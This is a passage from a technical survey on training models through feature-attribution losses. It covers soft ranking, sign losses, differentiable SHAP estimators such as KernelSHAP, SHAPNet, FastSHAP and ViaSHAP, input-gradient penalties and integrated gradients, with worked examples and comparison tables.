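The loss applied to the soft ranks matters too. Maximising the Spearman correlation is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the ranks when they are hard and have no ties, but not when they are soft. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the soft ranks (1.91, 1.93, 2.16) are already in the right order, but their squared distance from the target ranks (1, 2, 3) is 1.54. A squared loss would keep pushing the magnitudes apart, and the model could reduce it by scaling up all its logits. The correlation with the target is 0.90, and scaling the attributions up slightly doesn't change it.

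Blondel and colleagues tested the squared loss on a different problem, training linear models to rank labels. Applying the loss to soft ranks instead of directly to the models' scores improved the Spearman correlation on 15 of 21 datasets, made little difference on 4 and reduced it on 2. They used hard ranks at test time, which is possible because soft ranks never reverse the order of the scores.

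Sampled attributions are noisy, unlike the scores of labels, which are exact. Suppose the estimated magnitudes of income and credit history have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their true magnitudes differ by only 0.02, so about 44 percent of the estimates put them in the wrong order. Taking absolute values also inflates small attributions. With the same noise, a feature whose positive and negative contributions cancel to zero has an average estimated magnitude of 0.08, which is larger than job's true magnitude. A ranking loss may therefore need to average over many more draws than a squared penalty, at least when it has to separate features of similar importance.

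### Other ways to soften a ranking

A simpler soft rank compares every pair of features. The hard rank of feature $i$ is one plus the number of features with a larger magnitude. Replacing each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid $\sigma$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, gives

$$\tilde r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_j - m_i}{\tau}\right).$$

For the example with $\tau = 0.1$, the soft ranks are (1.53, 1.64, 2.83). With $\tau = 0.01$, they are (1.12, 1.88, 3.00). At this lower $\tau$, the derivative of income's rank with respect to its own magnitude is −10.5, whereas the projection with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives zero. The sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero, but for job, whose magnitude is far below the other two, it is too small to matter.

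A developer who cares about only one comparison can write a loss for it directly, without ranks. If income should matter more than job, the loss can be $\max(0, \delta - (m_{\text{income}} - m_{\text{job}}))$, which is positive until $m_{\text{income}}$ exceeds $m_{\text{job}}$ by a margin $\delta$.

Optimal transport treats ranking as a problem of moving mass. Each feature has one unit of mass, each rank has room for one unit, and the penalty for moving mass is larger when a feature's magnitude is a poor fit for the rank. The plan with the lowest total penalty sends each feature to its own rank. Adding a term such as entropy to the total spreads each feature over several ranks, and its soft rank is the average of those ranks weighted by mass. The usual solver, the Sinkhorn algorithm, makes many passes over a table with one entry for each pair of feature and rank.

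Blondel and colleagues compared the three approaches in an image classification experiment with 100 classes, using each to rank the class scores. They measured memory use separately, on batches of 128 vectors of random scores.

| Method | Growth in time with n items | Training time, 100 classes | Ran out of memory during backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise sigmoids | n² | 16 hours | from n = 2,500 |
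| Permutahedron projection | n log n | 21 hours | not up to n = 5,000 |
| Optimal transport | n² per pass | 29 hours | from n = 1,000 |

The pairwise method was the fastest, even though it scales as $n^2$, because it ran on a GPU while the projection ran on a CPU. But it wasn't more accurate than the standard classification loss, whereas the other two methods were slightly more accurate.

Tabular models often have only a few dozen features, so speed and memory are rarely a reason to avoid the pairwise method. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features and 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Ranking single pixels isn't very meaningful anyway. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* applies its top-*k* metrics to super-pixels, which are larger patches of an image.

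Another option is a sorting network, which compares pairs of numbers in a fixed pattern and swaps those in the wrong order. The soft version swaps them partially. For 0.30 and 0.28 with $\tau = 0.1$, the sigmoid of the difference divided by $\tau$ is 0.55, so the larger output is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.291 and the smaller is 0.289. Tracking these mixtures gives soft ranks as well as sorted values.

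With the ordinary sigmoid, this network's gradient can have the wrong sign. Once one number exceeds the other by more than about $1.28\tau$, raising the larger one further slightly lowers the smaller output. Monotone sorting networks avoid this by using other S-shaped functions.

In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) collect these methods in two open-source libraries, one for JAX and one for PyTorch. They timed soft sorting of 4,096 numbers in JAX, including the backward pass. The sorting network took 1.0 millisecond, about 3.8 times as long as an ordinary sort. Two methods based on softmax-like weights, SoftSort and NeuralSort, took 16 and 37 milliseconds. Optimal transport was among the slowest methods, and Blondel and colleagues' projection used the least memory.

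For optimal transport, the libraries standardise the inputs and squash them into the range from 0 to 1, so the developer doesn't have to retune the smoothing when the attributions' scale changes.

They also offer a soft top-*k*, which gives every feature a membership between 0 and 1. A trainable version of feature agreement multiplies each feature's memberships in two explanations, adds up the products and divides by *k*. If the memberships are fractional, the result is below 1 even for two identical explanations. For example, with two features, *k* = 1 and memberships of 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.505. The loss therefore also rewards a wider gap between the features just inside and just outside the top *k*.

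The libraries also support the straight-through method described earlier for decision trees, in which the soft function supplies the gradient but the printed loss is the true metric. Paulus and colleagues warn about a problem with products, which affects signed rank agreement because that metric multiplies a test for equal ranks by a test for equal signs. By the product rule, the gradient of each test is multiplied by the value of the other. If a feature fails both tests, both values are zero and it gets no gradient, even though it needs correction the most. Applying the straight-through method once to the whole product solves this.

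### Signs

The obvious smooth substitute for a sign is $\tanh(\phi/\tau)$, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an attribution should be positive, and the loss is $-\tanh(\phi/0.1)$. An alternative is the hinge loss

$$\max(0,\; \delta - s\,\phi),$$

where $s$ is the required sign, 1 or −1, and $\delta$ is a margin. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the attribution upwards, with $s = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$:

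| Attribution | Push from tanh | Push from hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |

With tanh, the gradient at an attribution of −0.5 is about 5,000 times smaller than at one of 0.02, so the loss barely corrects a clearly wrong sign. The hinge's gradient stays the same size until the attribution passes the margin, and is zero after that. Tanh may still be useful if some of the required signs are wrong, since a few strongly conflicting examples cannot dominate the gradient. A larger $\tau$ gives attributions far from zero a larger gradient, but makes tanh a poorer approximation of the sign.

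The required sign often depends on the example. If a higher income should always lower the predicted risk, the attribution for income should be negative for applicants with above-average incomes, positive for those with below-average incomes, and close to zero for those with average incomes. A developer can set $s$ separately for each applicant and make the margin proportional to the distance between the applicant's income and the average.

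To make two explainers agree on signs, the developer can detach the signs of one explainer's attributions and use them as targets for the other. A simpler loss penalises the product of the two attributions when it is negative, but the model can also avoid this penalty by shrinking either attribution to zero.

### The absolute value at zero

Ranking by magnitude uses the absolute value of each attribution, whose derivative is 1 for a positive attribution and −1 for a negative one. A loss that moves a feature up the ranking therefore pushes its attribution further from zero without changing its sign. If credit history has an attribution of −0.02 and should matter more, the loss makes it more negative, even if the expert expected a positive effect. When direction matters, a sign loss is needed as well as the ranking loss.

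The absolute value has no derivative at zero. PyTorch uses a derivative of zero there, so a ranking loss cannot increase the size of an attribution that is exactly zero. Near zero, noise can flip the derivative between −1 and 1 from one training step to the next.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, first posted in February 2026, smooths the absolute value by replacing $|\phi|$ with

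$$\phi \tanh(\beta\phi).$$

This function is zero at zero and close to $|\phi|$ elsewhere, with a largest error of about $0.28/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the magnitudes 0.30 and 0.28 barely change, but 0.05 becomes 0.023. The default smooth form of the soft absolute value in SoftJAX and SoftTorch is the same function, with $\beta = 1/(2\tau)$.

To get confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value, the paper lets $\beta$ grow with the number of observations $n$. It must grow fast enough for the smoothing error to disappear, but slower than $\sqrt{n}$ to limit the curvature. Training involves a similar trade-off, but this rule doesn't determine $\beta$ there. The curvature is at most $2\beta$, so by Hu and colleagues' bound from the previous section, the sampling bias with $m$ draws is at most $\beta\sigma^2/m$. A sharper approximation therefore needs more draws to keep the same bound.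 Smoothing doesn't help a feature whose attribution is exactly zero, because the slope there is still zero.

### Combining ranks and values

Schwarzschild and colleagues call their agreement loss PEAR, short for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. It combines the Pearson correlation $p$ of the attributions with the Spearman correlation $s$ of their magnitudes, using soft ranks for the latter:

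$$\text{agreement} = \mu\, s + (1 - \mu)\, p$$

They set $\mu$ to 0.75 in most experiments after a coarse search and found that the best value varied with the dataset and the agreement metric.

Pearson and Spearman correlations each miss some disagreements between attributions. The attributions (0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) have a Pearson correlation of 0.999 because the first feature dominates both, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.2. The attributions (0.30, −0.28, 0.05) and (−0.30, 0.28, −0.05) have a Pearson correlation of −1 because every sign is reversed, but the Spearman correlation of their magnitudes is 1 because the magnitudes are identical.

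Mixing the two may not rank these disagreements sensibly. With $\mu = 0.75$, the pair with every sign reversed scores 0.50, while the pair that differs only in the order of two minor features scores 0.40. Pearson correlation doesn't reliably measure sign agreement either, because it subtracts each explanation's average. For example, adding 0.4 to every attribution in (0.30, −0.28, 0.05) gives (0.70, 0.12, 0.45). The Pearson correlation between these explanations is exactly 1, although the second attribution has changed sign. Where signs matter, a separate hinge loss targets them more directly.

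The formula for the full loss contains a sign error. It reads

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\mu\, s + (1 - \mu)\, p\bigr),$$

and minimising this would push the correlations towards −1, making the explainers disagree. Anyone implementing it should subtract the second term. The formulas for the two correlations also divide by the lengths of the original vectors instead of the vectors with their averages subtracted. Under that formula, the ranks (1, 2, 3) have a correlation of only 0.14 with themselves. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the code presumably uses the correct versions of both.

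Schwarzschild and colleagues don't report how much they smoothed the ranks, which affects what the Spearman term measures. If all the magnitudes in each explanation lie within a range narrower than $\varepsilon$, every feature shares one average, and the soft ranks are a shifted and rescaled copy of the magnitudes. The soft Spearman correlation then equals the Pearson correlation of the magnitudes and contains no separate information about order. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this happens whenever all the attributions are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The two explainers may also produce attributions on different scales, so a single $\varepsilon$ can give hard ranks for one and heavily smoothed ranks for the other.

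*EXAGREE* (2024) also trains on rankings, but it searches a set of models with similar accuracy for the one whose explanations agree best with the views of the people who use them, while remaining faithful to the model. A differentiable attribution network computes the attributions and monotone differentiable sorting ranks them, so the search can use gradients. This is more efficient than training many models and choosing the best, and searching only accurate models limits how much accuracy can be lost to improve agreement.

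## Can SHAP be differentiated without input gradients?

Yes, exact SHAP values can be differentiated with ordinary backpropagation alone, but computing them takes too many model outputs when there are many features. A developer can reduce the computation by sampling some of the outputs, using a network whose structure makes SHAP values quick to compute, or training a network to predict the values.

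### Differentiating KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP runs the model on inputs with some features switched off, then fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values, and *VisFIS* uses their closed form:

$$\hat\phi = (S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W\, Y$$

- $S$ has a row for each mask and a column for each feature, with a 1 if the feature is present and a 0 if a baseline value replaces it.
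- $Y$ holds the model's output for each mask minus its output on the baseline.
- $W$ is a diagonal matrix containing the weight of each mask.

The weight of a mask with $|s|$ of the $d$ features present comes from the Shapley kernel:

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|s|}\,|s|\,(d-|s|)}$$

The kernel is largest for masks with very few or nearly all features present. It is infinite for the mask with every feature present, so *VisFIS* manually assigns that mask a large weight, which makes the estimates add up to the total change in output. These weights suit masks drawn with equal probability. If the program instead draws masks in proportion to the kernel, all masks other than the full one should have equal weights, because weighting them by the kernel would apply it twice.

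Neither $S$ nor $W$ depends on the model's parameters, so the program can compute $A = (S^\top W S)^{-1}S^\top W$ before it runs the model. If $z_j$ is the input under mask $j$ and $b$ is the baseline, then

$$\frac{\partial \hat\phi_i}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial f(z_j)}{\partial\theta} - \frac{\partial f(b)}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

This is a fixed combination of ordinary output gradients, with no second derivative.

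For the small model $f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_1x_2^2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the three masks are $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone and both. As the weight on the last mask grows, the calculation approaches

$$\hat\phi = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ 0 \\ a+c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a + \tfrac{c}{2} \\ \tfrac{c}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

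The derivatives of the three outputs with respect to $c$ are 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the first row gives 1/2, the correct derivative for $x_1$. With a weight of 1,000 on the last mask, the result is 0.4999, but with a weight of 1 it is 0.4.

For the single ReLU unit in the section on backpropagation, this method also recovers the derivatives that double backpropagation missed.

### Using fewer masks

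Even with as many masks as features, the minimum for a unique solution, KernelSHAP's estimates can be far off. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2x_3$, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so each SHAP value is 1/3. The estimates depend on which masks the regression uses alongside the full one:

| Features present in the other masks | Estimates for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
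|---|---|
| {x₁}, {x₂} | 0, 0, 1 |
| {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} | 1, −1, 1 |
| All six possible masks | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In this symmetric example, errors cancel over many random masks. But a squared penalty is still too high, for the same reason as with expected gradients.

Accurate SHAP estimates for images take too much computation to produce during training. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for image models with 196 patches.

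*VisFIS* reduces computation by explaining only $k$ of the $d$ features for each example. The other features stay switched off in every mask, and the program drops their columns from $S$. This needs only about $k$ masks, and the selected features vary over the course of training.

However, this changes what the attributions measure. In the small model, explaining $x_1$ alone gives $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = a$, and explaining $x_2$ alone gives 0. Neither estimate contains $c$, so alternating between the two features would never penalise their interaction. With $k = 2$ and 15 features, each explained feature is paired with a particular other feature only one time in 14.

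This may matter little for accuracy. *VisFIS* trained models with SHAP values on a visual question-answering dataset with 15 image regions. Their accuracy was 71.05 percent with 2 extra passes through the network per example, and 71.18 percent with either 15 or 30. But as with expected gradients, accuracy alone doesn't show how the attributions changed.

### Sampling feature orderings

Another way to estimate SHAP values is to draw a random ordering of the features, start from the baseline and switch the features on one by one. Each feature's estimate is the change in output when that feature is switched on. One ordering takes $d + 1$ model evaluations. The estimates always add up to the total change in output, and their expected values are the exact SHAP values.

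In the small model, the estimate for $x_1$ is $a$ if $x_1$ switches on first and $a + c$ if it switches on second. The derivative with respect to $c$ is therefore 0 or 1, which averages to 1/2. A squared penalty again needs two independent orderings to avoid bias. Pairing each ordering with its reverse reduces the noise, and gives exact values if no interaction involves more than two features.

Sampling feature orderings also works better than partial KernelSHAP when the model can be run only a few times. To explain one feature, the program draws a random ordering, switches on every feature that comes before the one being explained, and compares the model's outputs with that feature on and off. This takes two model outputs and doesn't systematically leave out interactions.

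The result also depends on how the other features are sampled. *VisFIS* tests Average Effect, which compares outputs with a feature present and absent while switching the other features on at random. It states that this method matches KernelSHAP, given enough samples, if the features switch on independently, but that is not true in general. If each feature in $x_1x_2x_3$ has a 50 percent chance of being present, the other two are both present a quarter of the time, so the method gives 1/4 instead of the Shapley value of 1/3. Drawing the probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each mask would fix this, because the average of $p^2$ is then 1/3.

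### Networks that compute SHAP values as they run

Wang and Wang reduce the computation needed for SHAP values by limiting how many features each part of the network receives. Their building block, the Shapley module, contains a small neural network that usually takes two to four features. The module runs this network on every subset of those features, which means four runs for two features, and outputs their exact SHAP values.

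Many modules together carry out a Shapley transform. For a function $f$ with outputs $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the transform replaces each feature $i$ with its SHAP values for all of those outputs:

$$[\Omega(x, f)]_{i,j} = \phi_i(f_j, x)$$

A shallow network of this kind, called a Shallow SHAPNet, adds up its modules' outputs to make a prediction. The SHAP values of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' SHAP values, so adding up the modules' SHAP values gives exact values for the network. With 30 features and a module for every pair, computing them takes 1,740 runs of a tiny network instead of over a billion runs of an ordinary one.

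A network of pair modules can't represent an interaction between three features, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. A Deep SHAPNet therefore stacks several Shapley transforms, grouping the features differently in each layer so that more of them can interact. Its final values are not exact SHAP values in general, but they still add up to the prediction, and a feature at its baseline still gets zero.

A two-layer example shows why. Suppose the first layer computes the small model with $a = c = 1$, which gives SHAP values of 1.5 and 0.5, and the second layer squares their sum. Applying the Shapley formula to the second layer, with zero as the baseline, gives 3 and 1. But the whole network computes $f(x)^2$, whose exact SHAP values are 2.5 and 1.5. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2023) makes the same criticism, that SHAPNets attribute correctly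 within each layer but not across the whole model.

The error in the Deep SHAPNet's own values can be noticeable. On a dataset of yeast proteins with 8 features, Wang and Wang report an average error of 0.05 for the Deep SHAPNet and 0.015 for KernelSHAP with 77 samples. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the Deep SHAPNet was more accurate, with an error of 0.017 compared with 0.037 for KernelSHAP.

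SHAPNets need about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. Their accuracy was close to that of comparable networks, for example 82.1 percent against 80.0 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The synthetic regression test is uninformative, though. It contains a product of 16 features, each between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product never exceeds 0.000016. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a model that ignores the interaction does just as well.

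The SHAP values are the activations of the network's last layer, so a penalty on them needs only ordinary backpropagation. Wang and Wang tried an $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values, to concentrate the attributions on a few features. They also tried an $\ell_\infty$ penalty, the largest absolute value, to spread them out. On the breast cancer data, the results were:

| Penalty | Sparsity of SHAP values | Relative spread of their sizes | Accuracy |
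|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | 2.04 | 0.960 |
| ℓ₁ | 0.841 | undefined | 0.960 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.429 | 1.28 | 0.957 |

The $\ell_1$ penalty made the values much sparser without reducing accuracy. The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, may be undefined because every value was zero for some patients. The $\ell_\infty$ penalty made the sizes more even, as intended, but also doubled the sparsity.

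*InstaSHAP* uses a related restriction. Its model is a sum of functions, each of which takes a small group of features. During training, the model receives random subsets of the features and includes a function in the sum only if all its inputs are present. This lets the model produce Shapley values in one forward pass.

### Learned explainers

FastSHAP leaves the original model unrestricted and trains a second network, the explainer, to predict its SHAP values. Jethani and colleagues train the explainer's parameters $\psi$ with the loss

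$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x;\psi)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the subsets $S$ come from the Shapley kernel. This is KernelSHAP's regression, but with one network fitting all the inputs instead of a new regression for each. It doesn't require any true SHAP values. On datasets of news articles, census records and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match the explainer's accuracy.

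Adding a penalty on this fast explainer's output to the training loss has no effect on the original model if $\psi$ is fixed. The output depends on $\psi$, not on the model's parameters $\theta$, so the penalty's derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero.

There is one partial exception. To make the predicted values add up correctly, FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among the features:

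$$\hat\phi_i^{\text{eff}} = \hat\phi_i + \frac1d\Bigl(v_x(D) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_j\hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features, so the model's output enters the attribution. If $v$ uses the model directly, some gradient reaches $\theta$, but it is the same for every feature. In the small model, both attributions get a gradient of (1/2, 1/2) with respect to $a$ and $c$. The correct gradients are (1, 1/2) for $x_1$ and (0, 1/2) for $x_2$. A penalty on the attribution of $x_2$ would therefore also reduce $a$, even though the correct attribution of $x_2$ does not depend on $a$.

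The explainer also goes out of date as the model trains. Suppose Jethani and colleagues' method fits it perfectly at $a = 0, c = 1$, where both SHAP values are 0.5. If the model then moves to $a = 1, c = 0$, the correct values become 1 and 0, but the explainer still outputs 0.5 for both. The normalisation doesn't correct this, because both pairs of values sum to 1.

Retraining the explainer after every few model updates would keep its values current, but would not provide the missing derivative. Implicit differentiation could provide it in principle, but that would again require second derivatives, as well as solving a large system of equations at each step.

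By default, FastSHAP also uses a third network, a surrogate that learns to imitate the model's predictions when features are missing. Fan, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, object that the explainer then explains the surrogate, not the model. *Gnothi Seauton* attaches a small side network to the model to produce Shapley values, but like FastSHAP, it leaves the original model unchanged, so it has the same limitation as a training signal.

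*SHAPNN* (Cheng, Qu and Lee, 2023) does use FastSHAP's loss while training a predictor. One block of the network learns to predict the SHAP values of tree models trained beforehand, rather than those of the network itself, and the final layer receives these predicted values along with the data. This gives the network information from the trees about which features are useful. On census data, it raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples) from 0.839 to 0.852 for a simple network. The predicted values are not reliable explanations of the network's own predictions, because the final layer can use them in any way or ignore them.

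### Training the predictor to explain itself

The missing derivative returns if the predictor and the explainer are the same network. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, propose ViaSHAP, a network that outputs one number per feature and predicts their sum. The training loss adds FastSHAP's loss to the prediction loss, but takes $v$ from the network itself:

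$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(F(x_S) - F(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad F(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

The second term is a consistency loss. For each random subset of features, it compares the network's prediction from those features alone with the sum of the values the network assigned them when given the full input. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the values are exact SHAP values at the global optimum, but real training only approaches that optimum.

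The consistency loss can also weaken the interactions a model learns. Even with exact SHAP values, the small model's consistency loss is $c^2/4$, because no additive explanation can reproduce an interaction for every subset. Joint training can lower this remaining loss by shrinking the interaction, whereas FastSHAP cannot because its target model is fixed. Suppose the data require $a = 0$ and an output of 2 at (1, 1). With a squared-error loss and $\beta = 10$, ViaSHAP's default, the total loss is lowest at $c \approx 0.57$, although the correct value is 2.

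How much this matters in practice is less clear. Across 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP had a higher average rank than XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, though the difference was not statistically significant. That version used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions. Versions built from standard layers ranked below all the other methods. Performance was robust to $\beta$ unless $\beta$ rose 200-fold or more. But the measure was AUC, which doesn't change if all the scores shrink in proportion.

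Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, apply the idea to a model that learns from thousands of synthetic datasets and can then predict outcomes for a new table without further training. The consistency loss reduced predictive performance more clearly here, with AUC on their validation datasets falling from 0.829 to 0.777 when they raised the loss's weight from 1 to 50. With a suitable weight, the model matched a similar one without SHAP values, at an AUC of 0.848.

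Their ablation also shows that making the predictions add up is not enough to match KernelSHAP's values. On 14 datasets with few features, the average $R^2$ between the model's values and KernelSHAP's, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.96 with the consistency loss and 0.18 without it. The model took 0.06 seconds to explain each dataset, and KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. However, training is slower because each subset needs several forward passes with different background rows.

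Fan and colleagues use the same kind of loss for images. Their network assigns a value to each of 196 patches and adds up the values, which are checked with a second pass on a masked image. The masked pass leaves out patches in a vision transformer and sets them to zero in a convolutional network. Their version of the transformer reached 76.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, compared with 75.0 percent for the standard transformer. But their version started from a pretrained model and received extra fine-tuning, so the gain may not come from the SHAP loss. HarsanyiNet, whose structure is designed to compute Shapley values, reached 67.1 percent.

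These three joint methods train the values to be accurate, not to meet a developer's target. A developer could add an explanation loss $\Omega$ using ordinary backpropagation, but the network could then lower it by misreporting. In the small model, suppose the predictions stay fixed and the added penalty is $\lambda\phi_2^2$. The reported value of $x_2$ that minimises the combined loss is

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}.$$

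If $\lambda = \beta$, the network outputs half the true SHAP value without relying on $x_2$ any less. A separate KernelSHAP calculation after training would reveal this.

### The options compared

The table compares these methods with expected gradients. "Derivative" means the highest order of derivative that an explanation loss needs.

| Method | Derivative | Model calls per example | Accuracy of the values | Restrictions on the model |
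|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients, n draws | Second | n, each with an extra backward pass | Equal to SHAP only for some models | Works best with smooth activations |
| Exact SHAP, one baseline | First | 2ᵈ | Exact | None |
| KernelSHAP, m masks | First | About m | Approaches exact as m grows | None |
| KernelSHAP, k features | First | About k | Omits interactions with the other features | None |
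| One feature ordering | First | d + 1 | Noisy, but correct on average | None |
| Shallow SHAPNet | First | 1, at about 4 times the computation | Exact | Sum of functions of a few features each |
| Deep SHAPNet | First | 1, at about 4 times the computation | Correct total, but not exact | Layers of Shapley modules |
| ViaSHAP and similar | First | 1, plus at least 1 per mask | Approximate | One output per feature, added up |
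| FastSHAP, fixed explainer | No useful derivative | 1 call to the explainer | Approximate, and outdated once the model changes | None |

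## Which other attribution methods can be trained through?

An explanation loss can use any attribution computed from the model in differentiable steps. Most alternatives to SHAP need less computation, but they can give a low or zero score to a feature the model relies on, and training then has little or no effect on that reliance.

### The input gradient

Ross and colleagues use the simplest alternative, the input gradient itself. Their explanation loss is

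$$\Omega = \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$.

They chose the summed log-probabilities because these worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. A penalty on the slope of a probability $p$ fades as the model becomes more confident. The slope of the summed log-probabilities is the slope of the difference between the logits times $1-2p$, a factor whose magnitude approaches 1 as confidence grows. This factor is zero at $p = 0.5$, so an example exactly on the decision boundary adds nothing to the penalty.

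The penalty needs no baseline and only one extra backward pass to get the gradients. Computing them involves no random draws, so squaring them causes no sampling bias. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues computed the gradients for a digit image in 0.000045 seconds, while LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain the same kind of image.

They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. Penalising the gradients in the squares raised test accuracy to about 96 percent, the level the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

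Another experiment used tiny colour images that a model could classify using a rule about either the corner pixels or the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or only 50 if every batch included annotated ones.

The method can also be used to find alternative rules without annotations. Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients, train a new model with a penalty on those features, and then repeat the process. On the colour images, the second model learned the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing because no other rule was left.

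Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the weight $\lambda$ when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two losses are about equal. Setting $\lambda$ too high or too low by a factor of ten made little difference.

### Saturation

The input gradient describes only small changes around the input. Consider a model with one feature:

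$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output has saturated, so the gradient is 0 even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x = 0$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is also the SHAP value.

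Saturation removes the training signal too. If we multiply the model by a trainable weight $w$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is still 0 for every $w$, so a penalty on it never changes $w$. The integrated gradient is $w$, so penalising its square pushes $w$ towards zero.

Features with only two values are especially prone to this problem. A network's output can rise steeply between 0 and 1 but be flat at both ends, which gives a gradient of zero for every training example. Log-probabilities don't help, because they only counteract the flattening caused by the softmax, not flat regions inside the network.

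### Integrated gradients during training

Integrated gradients avoids this problem but requires computing a gradient at many points. Liu and Avci's thirty-fold slowdown, from 1 minute of training to 30, came from using 50 points per attribution. With 10 points, training took 6 minutes, so each point added roughly half the ordinary training time.

Even these times leave out part of the network, because Liu and Avci treat the blended word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, as constants in the explanation loss. They do this partly because second derivatives through the embeddings are slow to compute. The explanation loss therefore changes only the later layers, and the embeddings change only in response to the task loss.

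Evenly spaced points are more accurate than the same number of random draws if the output is smooth and the baseline is fixed. In the small model from the earlier sections, with $a = 0$ and $c = 1$, the squared attribution of $x_1$ should be 0.111. Ten points, one in the middle of each tenth of the line, give 0.111, while ten random draws give 0.120 on average. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) also trains with integrated gradients, to align a small text classifier's word attributions with targets from outside the model.

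### Networks without bias terms

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) computes exact integrated gradients from a single gradient by removing the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, from a ReLU network.

The proof is short. Multiply the input by a positive number $\alpha$. Without biases, a layer's weights multiply its output by $\alpha$ as well, and so does a ReLU, because $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$. The whole network therefore scales with its input:

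$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives $\alpha\,\partial_i f(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\partial_i f(x)$, where $\partial_i f$ is the slope in feature $i$. Dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the slope is the same everywhere on the line from zero to $x$. Its average along the line is therefore the slope at the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\partial_i f(x)$$

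Multiplying the input by its gradient therefore gives the integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Such a network cannot reproduce the saturating example, because the example needs the constant 1.

More generally, if $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$, the integrated gradient is the input times the gradient divided by $k$. The small model with $a = 0$ has $k = 3$. At (1, 1), the input times the gradient is $(c, 2c)$, and dividing by 3 gives $(c/3, 2c/3)$, which matches the earlier calculation.

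Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-ranked. They also measured the average relative difference between input times gradient and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases (%) | Top-5 accuracy, without (%) | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases (%) | Difference, without (%) |
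|---|---|---|---|---|
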